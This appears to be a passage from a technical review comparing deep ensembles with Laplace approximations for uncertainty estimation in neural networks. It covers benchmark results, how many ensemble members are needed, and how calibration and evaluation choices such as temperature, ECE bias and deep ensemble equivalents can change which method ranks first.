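| Animal species, new camera sites | 70.8%, 1.51 | 75.2%, 1.07 | 69.4%, 1.57 |
| Land use, other years | 51.8%, 3.50 | 56.9%, 2.14 | 37.1%, 5.95 |
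| Treatments given to cells, new batches | 8.3%, 7.20 | 12.2%, 5.68 | 1.0%, 15.89 |
| Toxic comments, all groups | 91.6%, 0.207 | 91.6%, 0.204 | 91.6%, 0.207 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 65.5%, 0.815 | 65.9%, 0.800 | 65.4%, 0.816 |

The ensemble beat the single network on all the image tasks, by about two to five percentage points of accuracy and with substantially lower NLL. In the fine-tuned image tasks, it did so even though all its members began from the same pretrained weights and only the new last layer started from different random values.

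The Laplace approximation changed little on CIFAR-10. On the heaviest corruption, it reduced the ECE from 21.7% to 20.3%, while the ensemble had an ECE of 7.5%. This contradicts the 2021 finding that the two methods are competitive on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The studies' set-ups differ, including in network design, prediction method, and Seligmann and colleagues' use of diagonal curvature on this dataset.

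On animal species, the Laplace approximation lowered the ECE from 14.0% to 5.3%, but its accuracy and NLL were slightly worse than the single network's. The ensemble reached an ECE of 1.9% and had higher accuracy.

### Why did Laplace collapse on two of the tasks?

On land use and cell treatments, the Laplace approximation did much worse than the network it started from. There is good reason to suspect the tuning, though Seligmann and colleagues see the result as a fundamental failure of the approximation. As λ grows, the Gaussian shrinks towards the trained weights, and the predictions return to those of the single network. Trying a wide range of λ and keeping the value with the lowest NLL on suitable held-out data should therefore give results no worse than the single network's, apart from differences between the held-out and test data. Choosing λ by marginal likelihood does not ensure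 this. That method is the default in laplace-torch, whose tuning functions Seligmann and colleagues used.

They also replaced the probit formula with random samples, to treat all the methods alike, and took only ten samples for each prediction. The small number matters when there are many classes, and the cell task has 1,139 possible treatments. If the Gaussian adds a lot of random variation to each logit, the largest logit in any one sample probably belongs to a class that got a large random boost. Averaging ten such samples gives a prediction spread over ten wrong answers. With 100 samples, accuracy on this task rose from 1.0% to 6.1% and the NLL fell from 15.89 to 6.91.

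That NLL is better than the single network's 7.20, but even giving every treatment the same probability would score better than the single network, at ln 1139 = 7.04.

On the land-use task, using 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from about 22% to 24% in the region where the networks did worst, compared with 31% for the single network, so the Gaussian itself must have been too wide or badly shaped. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues had achieved good calibration on the same task with 10,000 samples and λ tuned by held-out NLL. Seligmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the two groups' starting networks. The tuning and the number of samples are at least as plausible as explanations, and no experiment has separated the three.

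The cell task also shows how ECE can mislead. With 100 samples, the Laplace approximation had an ECE of 3.7%, compared with 7.1% for the ensemble. The Laplace approximation was right half as often as the ensemble, but its confidence was correspondingly low.

### When neither method helps

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews. On both text tasks, ensembles and the Laplace approximation scored almost the same as a single network.

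Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members end up in the same mode because they all start from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks also shared pretrained weights and their ensembles did well. The number of training updates doesn't explain it either, since it was similar for the animal photographs (97,000) and the comments (84,000). The team thinks the language task or the network design is responsible but did not test other designs. A variational Gaussian over the last layers, fitted during training, raised accuracy on the reviews from 65.5% to 69.5% but more than doubled the ECE.

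The regression task was to estimate the wealth of African villages and towns from satellite images. The ensemble's NLL was 6.1, the single network's 11.9 and the Laplace approximation's 12.6. All three are very bad, for a reason that has little to do with epistemic uncertainty. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1, because learning it made some of the other methods unstable, but the networks were typically off by about 0.5. A single network with that noise level and a mean squared error of 0.267 has an NLL of

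½ ln(2π × 0.01) + 0.267 / (2 × 0.01) = −1.4 + 13.4 = 12.0

which is almost exactly what they measured. The disagreement between members made up for part of the missing noise. The Laplace approximation could have been useful here only with a much wider Gaussian, or with the noise variance tuned after training, which is what made the difference in the sine-wave experiment by Weber and colleagues.

The methods ranked in their usual order on two small tabular regression datasets, where the networks learned the noise. For house prices, the NLL was 2.33 for the ensemble, 2.52 for the Laplace approximation and 2.64 for the single network. For the energy use of buildings, it was 1.24, 1.65 and 1.70. Seligmann and colleagues repeated both tests after removing a middle range of inputs from the training data. The ensemble again had the lowest NLL of the three, but the error bars overlapped.

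### Distance from the Monte Carlo reference

Izmailov and colleagues had published the samples from their long Monte Carlo runs on CIFAR-10, so Seligmann and colleagues could check how closely each method approximates the Bayesian average. They measured this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both.

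| Method | Distance, ordinary images | Distance, heaviest corruption | Accuracy, heaviest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.172 | 0.390 | 68.9% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.169 | 0.380 | 69.0% |
| Ensemble | 0.144 | 0.310 | 73.3% |
| MC dropout | 0.132 | 0.277 | 62.9% |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.277 | 69.6% |
| Monte Carlo reference | 0 | 0 | 59.2% |

SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. SWAG and MC dropout each cover a single mode, but both came closer to the reference than the ensemble did. This is evidence against the view that taking one point from each of several modes always approximates the posterior better than covering the width of one mode. The last-layer Laplace approximation also covers one mode, but its results barely differed from the single network's.

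Izmailov and colleagues had already found that the reference predicts badly on corrupted images, so distance from it is not enough to choose a baseline. MC dropout came closer to the reference than the ensemble did, but its accuracy was six points lower than the single network's. The ensemble was the most accurate.

### Few training examples: spectra from a Mars rover

Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the methods on a scientific problem with little data. The Curiosity rover fires a laser at rocks and records the light from the hot gas this produces. A network uses this light to predict the amounts of nine oxides, such as silicon dioxide, in the rock. The study used labelled laboratory measurements of 375 samples for training and 48 for testing.

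The ensemble took some work. They trained 30 networks, but 19 of these got stuck predicting a constant value with a very large noise variance, so they dropped them and kept 11. The Laplace approximation covered the last layer, with a diagonal covariance and λ = 1. These are the averages over the nine oxides for 95% prediction intervals:

| | Ensemble | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 1.82 | 1.92 |
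| Share of true values inside the interval | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Average interval width | 5.02 | 4.44 |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 5.56 | 6.18 |

The ensemble did better on the interval score, a proper scoring rule that adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each true value outside it. The penalty is 40 times the value's distance from the interval.

Potassium oxide accounts for 79% of the total gap in score between the two methods. The Laplace intervals for this oxide contained only 87% of the true values, and their score was 7.22, compared with 2.82 for the ensemble. On the other eight oxides, the ensemble scored better on four, the Laplace approximation scored better on three, and they tied on one.

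The methods differed more clearly in the makeup of their uncertainty. Almost all the variance of the Laplace approximation was noise, and its epistemic part was close to zero for every test sample. The ensemble's epistemic part was larger and tended to be largest where the predictions were worst. Hinds and colleagues then applied the networks to 253 spectra from Mars, which differ from the laboratory data and come from rocks whose true composition is generally unknown. The ensemble's epistemic share rose for most of the oxides, as it should, while that of the Laplace approximation stayed negligible. Without true values, this test can show that the uncertainty rose on unfamiliar rocks, but not whether it rose by the right amount.

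Hinds and colleagues conclude that a single Gaussian cannot represent the posterior and that richer distributions are necessary. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the Laplace approximation was not working properly. They report that the curvature matrix was close to singular, which made the covariance unstable, and that changing λ or the choice of weights did not fix this. They chose the diagonal form partly for numerical stability, not because a full covariance would have been too large. The last layer has only 20 inputs and nine outputs, or 189 weights with biases, so a full covariance would have fewer than 36,000 entries. A user with a similar problem can fairly conclude that the ensemble had less numerical trouble, but it took 30 training runs to get 11 usable members.

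### Baselines in a 2026 paper on a third method

Many comparisons come from papers that propose another method and include both of these as baselines. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced a small add-on network in *Evidential Transformation Network* that rescales a trained model's logits by a different factor for each input. On CIFAR-10, they compared it with a three-member ensemble and a last-layer Laplace approximation with KFAC curvature.

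The ensemble was more accurate, at 90.7% against 89.1%. The measure for OOD detection was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages the share of ordinary images among those selected so far, going from the least uncertain image to the most uncertain. A random order gives an AUPR equal to the share of ordinary images in the mixture, rather than the 50% it gives for AUROC.

| Unfamiliar images | Uncertainty score | Ensemble | Laplace | Random order |
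|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Confidence | 83.7% | 77.2% | 28% |
| House numbers | Mutual information | 26.7% | 75.7% | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 85.8% | 85.0% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 48.7% | 84.6% | 50% |

The ensemble did better when the score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the Laplace approximation did far better when the score was mutual information. But the ensemble's mutual information was no better than a random order on either dataset. If this result is correct, the disagreement between members carried no information, which is hard to believe given what Hinds and colleagues and others found. Chun and colleagues say the members differed in the order of their training data. If the members also shared their starting weights, they would lack the larger of the two sources of variety that Fort and colleagues identified. Even so, an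 error in the calculation seems more likely than the disagreement being completely uninformative.

On ImageNet, Chun and colleagues started from a standard trained network with roughly 80% accuracy and adapted each method on 10,000 images, about ten per class. Fine-tuning on so few images reduced the single network's accuracy to 46.0%. The ensemble scored 27.0% and the Laplace approximation 69.8%. They attribute such losses to overfitting on the small adaptation set. An ensemble of well-trained networks would not score 19 points below a single one, so the Laplace approximation's lead here is not evidence of how the two methods compare in normal use.

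The paper gives the Laplace baseline an AUPR of 0.13% on the test of whether confident predictions are more often right. This is impossible for a classifier with 69.8% accuracy. Even if every wrong prediction had a higher confidence than every right one, the AUPR would be about 48%. Random guesses among 1,000 classes would give a figure near 0.1%. The accuracy may have come from one kind of prediction and the confidence from another, which used 20 random samples and may have collapsed as it did on the cell task. Because computing resources were limited, the ImageNet experiment used a diagonal approximation to the curvature, which would make a badly shaped Gaussian more likely.

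### The results side by side

In this table, "tie" means a difference that is very small or within the error bars. Results on shifted data with valid labels count under accuracy and calibration. The last column covers only tests of whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs.

| Study | Task | Members | Laplace variant | Accuracy | NLL or calibration | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
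| Daxberger and colleagues | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 5 | Last layer, KFAC or full | Laplace default kept the single network's accuracy | Laplace on ordinary images and, with the shift-robust variant, on corrupted ones | Ensemble |
| Daxberger and colleagues | Five WILDS tasks | 5, from mixed training methods | Last layer, KFAC or full | Mixed | Tie | Not tested |
| Seligmann and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and three WILDS image classification tasks | Mostly 5 | Last layer, diagonal or KFAC | Ensemble | Ensemble (NLL) | Not tested |
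| Seligmann and colleagues | Wealth from satellite images | 5 | Last layer, KFAC | Tie | Ensemble, with noise set too low for all methods | Not tested |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Two WILDS text tasks | 4 or 5 | Last layer, diagonal or KFAC | Tie | Tie | Not tested |
| Hinds and colleagues | Rock composition from spectra | 11 of 30 trained | Last layer, diagonal | Ensemble, narrowly | Ensemble (interval score) | Ensemble, without true values |
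| Chun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3 | Last layer, KFAC | Ensemble | Not tested | Ensemble by confidence, Laplace by mutual information |
| Chun and colleagues | ImageNet | 3 | Last layer, diagonal | No fair result | Not tested | No fair result |

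## Why five members, and is five enough?

Most of the ensembles in these comparisons had five members, although Chun and colleagues used three and Hinds and colleagues ended up with eleven. The number five comes from the paper that introduced deep ensembles. In its pseudocode, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5 as a default but don't explain why they prefer it to four or eight.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" tested every ensemble size from one to ten on ImageNet. The second network lowered the negative log-likelihood of the averaged prediction by 0.092, the fifth by 0.009 and the tenth by 0.002. Five networks achieved 88% of the improvement that ten did, with half the computation. There is no threshold at five, but it is a sensible compromise as a default. The paper did not test whether the disagreement between members had also settled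 by then.

### Ensemble size on shifted data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods on images, news articles and records of online ads, using both ordinary test data and data that they had altered by increasing amounts. Their ensembles had ten members. These are the CIFAR-10 results over 80 combinations of corruption type and severity, where the upper quartile is the score that a quarter of the combinations exceeded:

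| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Last-layer variational Gaussian | 0.431 | 0.732 | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.572 | 3.7% | 11.0% |

The ensemble had the best Brier scores, and its lead in calibration was largest on the most severe corruptions. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary images, helped much less on those corruptions. The study did not include a Laplace approximation. The most similar method it tested, the variational Gaussian over the last layer, did about as well as the single network.

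Ovadia and colleagues also varied the ensemble size, up to 50 on CIFAR-10, and concluded that about five networks "may be sufficient". Brier scores on images with increasing Gaussian blur kept improving as the ensembles grew, but most of the gain came from the first five networks. This extends the earlier finding to one kind of shifted data, but it still concerns only the averaged prediction.

### How later papers repeat the number

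Later papers differ on how many members are useful. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their 2026 survey that M = 5 is common in practice and that returns diminish beyond it. Thuy and Benoit say the original paper found little improvement beyond ten.

Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) used ten members in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, following advice from earlier work, but one of the papers they cite for this recommends five. The benefit of adding members shrinks smoothly, so a reader can place the cut-off almost anywhere.

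Ten is also common in recent work. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to stand in for simulations of a car's bumper beam. Larger ensembles appear mostly in experiments on ensemble size or as reference points. For example, Wild and colleagues trained 20-member ensembles on a toy loss, and Izmailov and colleagues compared a 50-member ensemble with Monte Carlo sampling.

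### Five members for a better prediction

Suppose that, over repeated training on new datasets with new random seeds, one network's prediction for some input has variance σ². Two networks trained on the same dataset have predictions with correlation ρ. The variance of a sum of M predictions then contains M terms equal to σ² and M(M − 1) terms equal to ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

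ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding members cannot remove the first term, which comes from the dataset they all share. The second term shrinks as 1/M, so five members remove 80% of it, ten remove 90% and twenty remove 95%.

The members share only their training data, so the fraction of epistemic uncertainty that comes from the data gives a rough value for ρ. Based on Jain and Bates's results, that fraction is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the skin-lesion images. With ρ = 0.1, an ensemble of five has 28% of a single network's variance and an ensemble of ten has 19%. With ρ = 0.4, they have 52% and 46%, so doubling the ensemble reduces variance less when data are scarce.

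Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. By this formula, that holds only while the seed contributes more to the average than the data does, which means M must be below (1 − ρ)/ρ. That limit is about nine members on CIFAR-10, three on ImageNet and one or two on skin lesions, so a five-member ensemble is already past it on the last two.

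### Five members for measuring disagreement

An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is a variance estimated from M predictions, and variances need many more samples than averages do. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian, the usual estimate has a relative standard error of

√(2/(M − 1))

This is 71% at five members. The next table compares the two purposes. Its last column gives the range that contains 95% of the estimates when the true variance is 1.

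| Members | Removable variance of the average removed | Relative standard error of the spread | 95% range of the estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 0.03 to 3.69 |
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 0.12 to 2.79 |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 0.30 to 2.11 |
| 20 | 95% | 32% | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 50 | 98% | 20% | 0.64 to 1.43 |

Two five-member ensembles trained the same way could easily give epistemic variances for the same input that differ by a factor of five. Estimating the variance with a relative error of 10% would take about 200 members if their predictions are Gaussian. That assumption is optimistic when one member occasionally disagrees strongly with the rest, because the estimate then depends on whether the ensemble includes such a member.

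The variance estimate is also too low on average. The members' mean lies closer to them than the true mean does, so the squared distances from it are too small. Dividing their sum by M − 1 corrects for this, but the standard ensemble formula divides by M and understates the variance by a fifth at five members and a tenth at ten. In the regression example from the section on ensembles, the variance of the five means was 0.032 by the standard formula and 0.040 after correction. The crash-simulation study also divides by M, so its band of two standard deviations is about 5% too narrow on average, but the random error in the band's width is much larger, about a quarter. Mutual information has roughly the same downward bias as the variance.

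The bias makes little difference if the estimate is only used to rank inputs, because it shrinks every estimate by the same factor, but the random error does affect the ranking. If one input has twice the true epistemic variance of another, and the members' predictions for the two inputs vary independently, five members rank the two correctly 74% of the time, ten members 84% and twenty 93%, compared with 50% for guessing. An OOD test that uses mutual information from five members will therefore tend to understate how well a larger ensemble's disagreement would separate the same inputs.

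The total uncertainty is much less affected than the epistemic part. In the regression example, a 71% error in the corrected epistemic part changes the total by only about 10%. Five members can be enough for a better prediction and a reasonable overall interval, but they are a poor basis for decisions that depend on the epistemic part alone, such as which inputs to label next.

### How fast the NLL settles

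Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, worked out how the NLL should fall as an ensemble grows. Let μ and s² be the mean and variance, over independently trained networks, of the probability given to the correct class of one input. The ensemble's average probability has mean μ and variance s²/M. Expanding its logarithm around μ, the first-order term averages to zero and the second-order term gives

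NLL_M ≈ −ln μ + s²/(2μ²M)

The second term is the penalty for having a finite ensemble. In the earlier scan example, five members gave probabilities of a tumour with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.052. If there is a tumour, the penalty is about 0.011 with five members and 0.005 with ten. The penalty is larger when the networks disagree more and when they give the correct class a low probability.

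The formula is exact only for large M, so Lobacheva and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for small ensembles. They trained many convolutional networks of two designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varied their width, and fitted the curve c + bM^a to the measured NLL. The curve fitted closely from a single network upwards, with an exponent a slightly above the theoretical −1, so the NLL fell slightly more slowly than 1/M.

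The original ImageNet results follow the simple 1/M rule almost exactly. Using only the results for one and four networks, the rule gives NLL ≈ 0.771 + 0.188/M:

| Members | Error rate | Measured NLL | NLL from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 19.3% | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.790 |
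| Unlimited | | | 0.771 |

A user can forecast the benefit of a larger ensemble before training it. Lobacheva and colleagues used six trained networks to estimate the NLL for ensembles of one to four members, then extrapolated to larger sizes. Their forecasting error was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the NLL.

Their clean curves depend on applying the temperature to each network before averaging. When they applied a fixed temperature after averaging, the NLL sometimes rose with ensemble size. The next section covers the under-confidence that can grow as members are added.

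### Do epistemic estimates settle as fast?

Landgraf and colleagues tested ensembles of two to twenty members on street scenes. Their network labels each pixel with an object type and estimates its distance. Going from two members to twenty raised the segmentation score (mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions) from 74.4% to about 76.3% and lowered the depth error from 7.46 to about 7.15.

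They measured uncertainty quality by how often predictions marked as certain were right and how often wrong predictions were marked as uncertain. Neither measure improved significantly beyond 12 members, and they recommend using slightly more than ten.

This result fits the fact that averaging 12 members removes 92% of the removable variance. It gives little information about the disagreement among members, because the uncertainty scored was the total. A measure of the epistemic part alone could well have kept improving.

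Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, report that estimating epistemic uncertainty took fewer ensemble members than estimating aleatoric uncertainty. They trained one ensemble on ordinary labels to estimate epistemic uncertainty and fine-tuned a second on the answers of several experts to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. For each combination of ensemble sizes, they removed the most uncertain questions from a set of multiple-choice questions about medical research and measured accuracy on the rest. Four members in the first ensemble did about as well as ten, while accuracy kept improving as the second grew to ten.

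The arithmetic suggests the opposite, since the aleatoric part is an average and the epistemic part is a variance. The result probably arose because the epistemic part hardly affected the score. The score is the gap between the accuracy curve and that of a perfect uncertainty estimate, so lower is better. It was 0.117 for a single network, 0.103 for the aleatoric part alone and 0.101 for the two parts together. When the epistemic part changes the score by only 0.002, noise in that part would be hard to detect. The experiment also covers only one task, with 450 training examples.

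The most direct test would be to train several separate five-member ensembles and compare their epistemic estimates on the same inputs. Until someone does that for a given task, the Gaussian calculation is a reasonable guide to how much the estimates would differ. A later section considers whether a Laplace approximation around each member helps, and at what ensemble size it stops helping.

### One ensemble as a baseline

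Many papers that propose a new method compare it with a single five-member ensemble. Fathullah and Gales (2022) do this in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, which trains one network to predict the spread of its own deliberately noisy outputs. They trained each single-network model five times and reported the variation across runs, but their tables show no variation for the deep ensembles.

The missing figure matters when the gaps are small. In one test, networks trained on CIFAR-100 had to tell its images from house numbers. When confidence was used to separate them, the ordinary ensemble had an AUROC of 0.845, and an ensemble of networks trained with the new method had 0.865. Single ordinary networks averaged 0.797, with two standard deviations equal to 0.056. For single networks trained with the new method, two standard deviations equaled 0.029.

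If an ensemble's AUROC varied as much as the average of five single-network scores, two standard deviations of the difference between the two ensembles would be about 0.028, which is larger than the observed gap of 0.020. This calculation is rough because an ensemble's AUROC is not the average of its members' scores, but it shows that the result could reverse with new random seeds.

Training five separate five-member ensembles takes 25 runs. Lobacheva and colleagues trained a large pool of networks and divided it into ensembles that share no members. Their 64 networks of one design yield 12 ensembles of five. They trained only 12 networks of the other design at its usual size, enough for two ensembles of five. They fitted curves only to ensemble sizes for which they had at least three ensembles to average.

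Someone with a smaller pool can draw overlapping ensembles. Ten networks contain 252 different groups of five, but these share members and so resemble one another more than separately trained ensembles would. For an averaged prediction, the variance between groups of M drawn from a pool of N is

(σ_s²/M)(1 − M/N)

where σ_s² is the variance due to the random seed. With M = 5 and N = 10, this is half the variance between independent ensembles, so the standard deviation between groups needs multiplying by √2. With N = 20 the factor is 1.15.

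With a pool of trained members, a paper can also report the baseline's score at several ensemble sizes. Beating five members but losing to eight is a weaker result than beating twenty. The larger sizes matter even more if the comparison uses mutual information or the variance between members, because five members give a noisy estimate of these quantities. A linearised Laplace approximation needs no samples to compute its variance, so it avoids this error. A five-member ensemble can therefore lose to it just because it has too few members to estimate their disagreement well.

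## How can evaluation and calibration choices distort the ranking?

A small gap between two methods can reverse with new random seeds, or when the evaluator keeps the same networks but changes the temperature, the score or the amount of tuning. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) studied these choices for image classifiers on ordinary test data and concluded that several common scores cannot rank methods fairly.

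### NLL at the wrong temperature

Suppose two classifiers each choose between two classes and give every prediction the same confidence:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL | NLL at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| B | 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A is more accurate than B, but B has the lower NLL because A is overconfident. Dividing A's logits by 2.1 lowers its confidence to 0.90 and makes its NLL much lower than B's. B is already calibrated, so its best temperature is 1.

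Ashukha and colleagues argue that evaluators should compare NLL only after giving each method its own optimal temperature. They call the resulting metric the calibrated log-likelihood, and its negative is a calibrated NLL. This way, no method scores better merely for fixing an error that adjusting the temperature could fix.

Ensembles and Laplace approximations usually lower a network's confidence, and almost anything that does so improves an overconfident network. On CIFAR-10, a KFAC Laplace approximation lost most of its lead over a single network on three of four network designs once both used their best temperatures. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles rose to first place on two designs after the same correction.

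Across the methods in the study, the correlation between calibrated NLL and accuracy was above 0.95. A last-layer Laplace approximation hardly changes accuracy, so it can improve this score only slightly, even if it gives useful information about unfamiliar inputs.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come with only a training set and a test set, which leaves no separate data for fitting a temperature. Holding out training images weakens the networks, which makes them hard to compare with published ones. Setting aside part of the test set avoids this, but the score is noisier because it rests on fewer images. Ashukha and colleagues reduce the noise with what they call test-time cross-validation:

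1. Split the test set at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on the first half and score the second with it, then swap the halves.
3. Repeat with five random splits and average the scores.

Every image contributes to the result and is scored with a temperature set using other images. The same procedure could set the prior precision of a Laplace approximation.

### Scores that do not compare across models

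Many papers test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong by computing an AUROC for how well its confidence separates wrong predictions from correct ones. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC is computed on a different detection problem.

Take two models tested on ten images. The first gets four wrong, and those are its four least confident predictions, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. The second gets only one wrong, its third least confident prediction. Seven of its nine correct predictions are more confident than the mistake, so its AUROC is 0.78. But suppose a user sends the least confident predictions to a person and keeps the rest:

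| Predictions sent to a person | Accuracy of the rest, first model | Accuracy of the rest, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The second model is at least as good at every step, although its AUROC is much lower. Plotting this kind of table gives an accuracy-rejection curve. Ashukha and colleagues prefer the area under this curve to the AUROC, and also to the plot of accuracy above each confidence threshold that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used. At a threshold of 0.9, an overconfident model may keep nearly all its predictions and a cautious one only a few, so the two accuracies are measured on different sets of images.

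The objection does not apply to most OOD tests, which use the same unfamiliar images for every model, so evaluators can compare AUROCs directly.

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a nonzero ECE on a finite test set. If a bin holds 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, the number correct will typically differ from 80 by a few. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance differences add up across bins instead of cancelling out.

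This bias depends on how a model's confidence is distributed. With 10,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99 has an expected ECE of about 0.08%, while one that spreads its predictions evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 1%. Ensembles and Laplace approximations often spread confidence more than a single network does, so a difference of half a percentage point in ECE may come from this bias alone.

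More elaborate versions of ECE may not fix this. Ashukha and colleagues tried one that gives each bin the same number of predictions and ignores very small probabilities. On CIFAR-100, its ranking of the methods changed with the number of bins and the cut-off for small probabilities.

### How many networks is a Laplace approximation worth?

A difference of 0.02 in NLL is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the network. Ashukha and colleagues translate such differences into a common unit, the number of independently trained networks that would do equally well. Their deep ensemble equivalent score, for a method that averages k predictions, is

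DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which NLL_ensemble(l) ≤ NLL_method(k)

A method's deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that would match its NLL, with both NLLs taken at their best temperatures. The DEE can be a fraction because the ensemble's NLL is interpolated between whole numbers of members. If one network has an NLL of 0.95, an ensemble of two has 0.87 and the method has 0.91, the method's DEE is 1.5.

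For a reliable scale, they trained 128 networks of each of four designs on each CIFAR dataset, and 50 on ImageNet. The table gives the range over the designs, for 100 averaged predictions on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KFAC Laplace | 1.1 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.0 |
| MC dropout (two designs) | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.5 | Not tested |
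| Variational Gaussian | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.2 |
| SWAG | 2.0 to 4.6 | 3.6 to 6.0 | Not tested |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 2.9 to 5.8 | 4.7 to 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.1 to 10.5 | 12.2 to 28.2 | Not tested |
| Snapshot ensembles | 17.2 to 100 | 6.2 to 26.8 | 4.2 |

The last three methods save many copies of the network during one long training run. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate so that training can move to a new mode between copies. Fast geometric ensembling uses shorter cycles and stays closer to one solution.

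Averaging 100 samples from the Laplace approximation helped less than adding one network in every case. On ImageNet, 50 samples gave a calibrated NLL of 0.934, compared with 0.938 for the single network and 0.823 for five independent networks. With five samples, the Laplace approximation scored 0.948, slightly worse than the single network.

Ashukha and colleagues obtained these scores with the sampled Laplace approximation by Ritter and colleagues, and did not test linearised predictions or the last-layer default of 2021. Neither of those changes accuracy much, so both would probably also score close to 1 on ordinary data.

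The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) also counts predictions but not training. A DEE of 1.5 is reasonable for a Laplace approximation, which needs only one training run. On CIFAR, the snapshot methods matched the quality of a deep ensemble with two to five times fewer training epochs, but needed up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction. The snapshot ensembles' score of 100 came from one network design on CIFAR-10, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the members of the ordinary ensemble had not trained for long enough in that case.

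### Why an average of calibrated networks is under-confident

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence each give an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 4, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, and the right probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. The average of the two forecasts is 0.8.

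If two forecasters read the same report, reasoned in the same way and both gave a probability of 0.8, their combined forecast should also be 0.8. Ensemble members share the training data and the input, but they make partly different mistakes, so their agreement is some extra evidence that they are right. A plain average of their predictions ignores this evidence.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a proof that needs no assumption about independence. On any input, a member's probability for the class the ensemble chooses is no higher than its probability for its own first choice. Averaged over members and inputs, this gives

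mean confidence of the ensemble ≤ average of the members' mean confidences

If each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's mean confidence is at most the members' average accuracy. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its average member, and in that case its accuracy exceeds its mean confidence.

Ashukha and colleagues found that one network design had an accuracy of 80.7% on CIFAR-100, and an ensemble of five reached 83.5%. If the members had been calibrated, the ensemble would have been under-confident by at least 2.8 percentage points, so its ECE would have been at least 2.8%.

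Most networks start out overconfident, so averaging their predictions initially moves them towards calibration. This is why an ensemble often looks well calibrated without temperature scaling, and can look worse when its members are better calibrated.

Wu and Gales tested this on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 held-out images. When they calibrated the members first, the ensemble was under-confident for every design they plotted. They then compared giving each member its own temperature before averaging with giving the averaged prediction one temperature. These are the ensembles' ECEs:

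| Network | No scaling | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Scaling after averaging was never worse, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for LeNet, a small, old design. Because the temperatures in this experiment minimised ECE instead of NLL, scaling after averaging lowered the ECE for DenseNet-100 but raised its NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Whether scaling appears to help therefore depends on which metric an evaluator reports.

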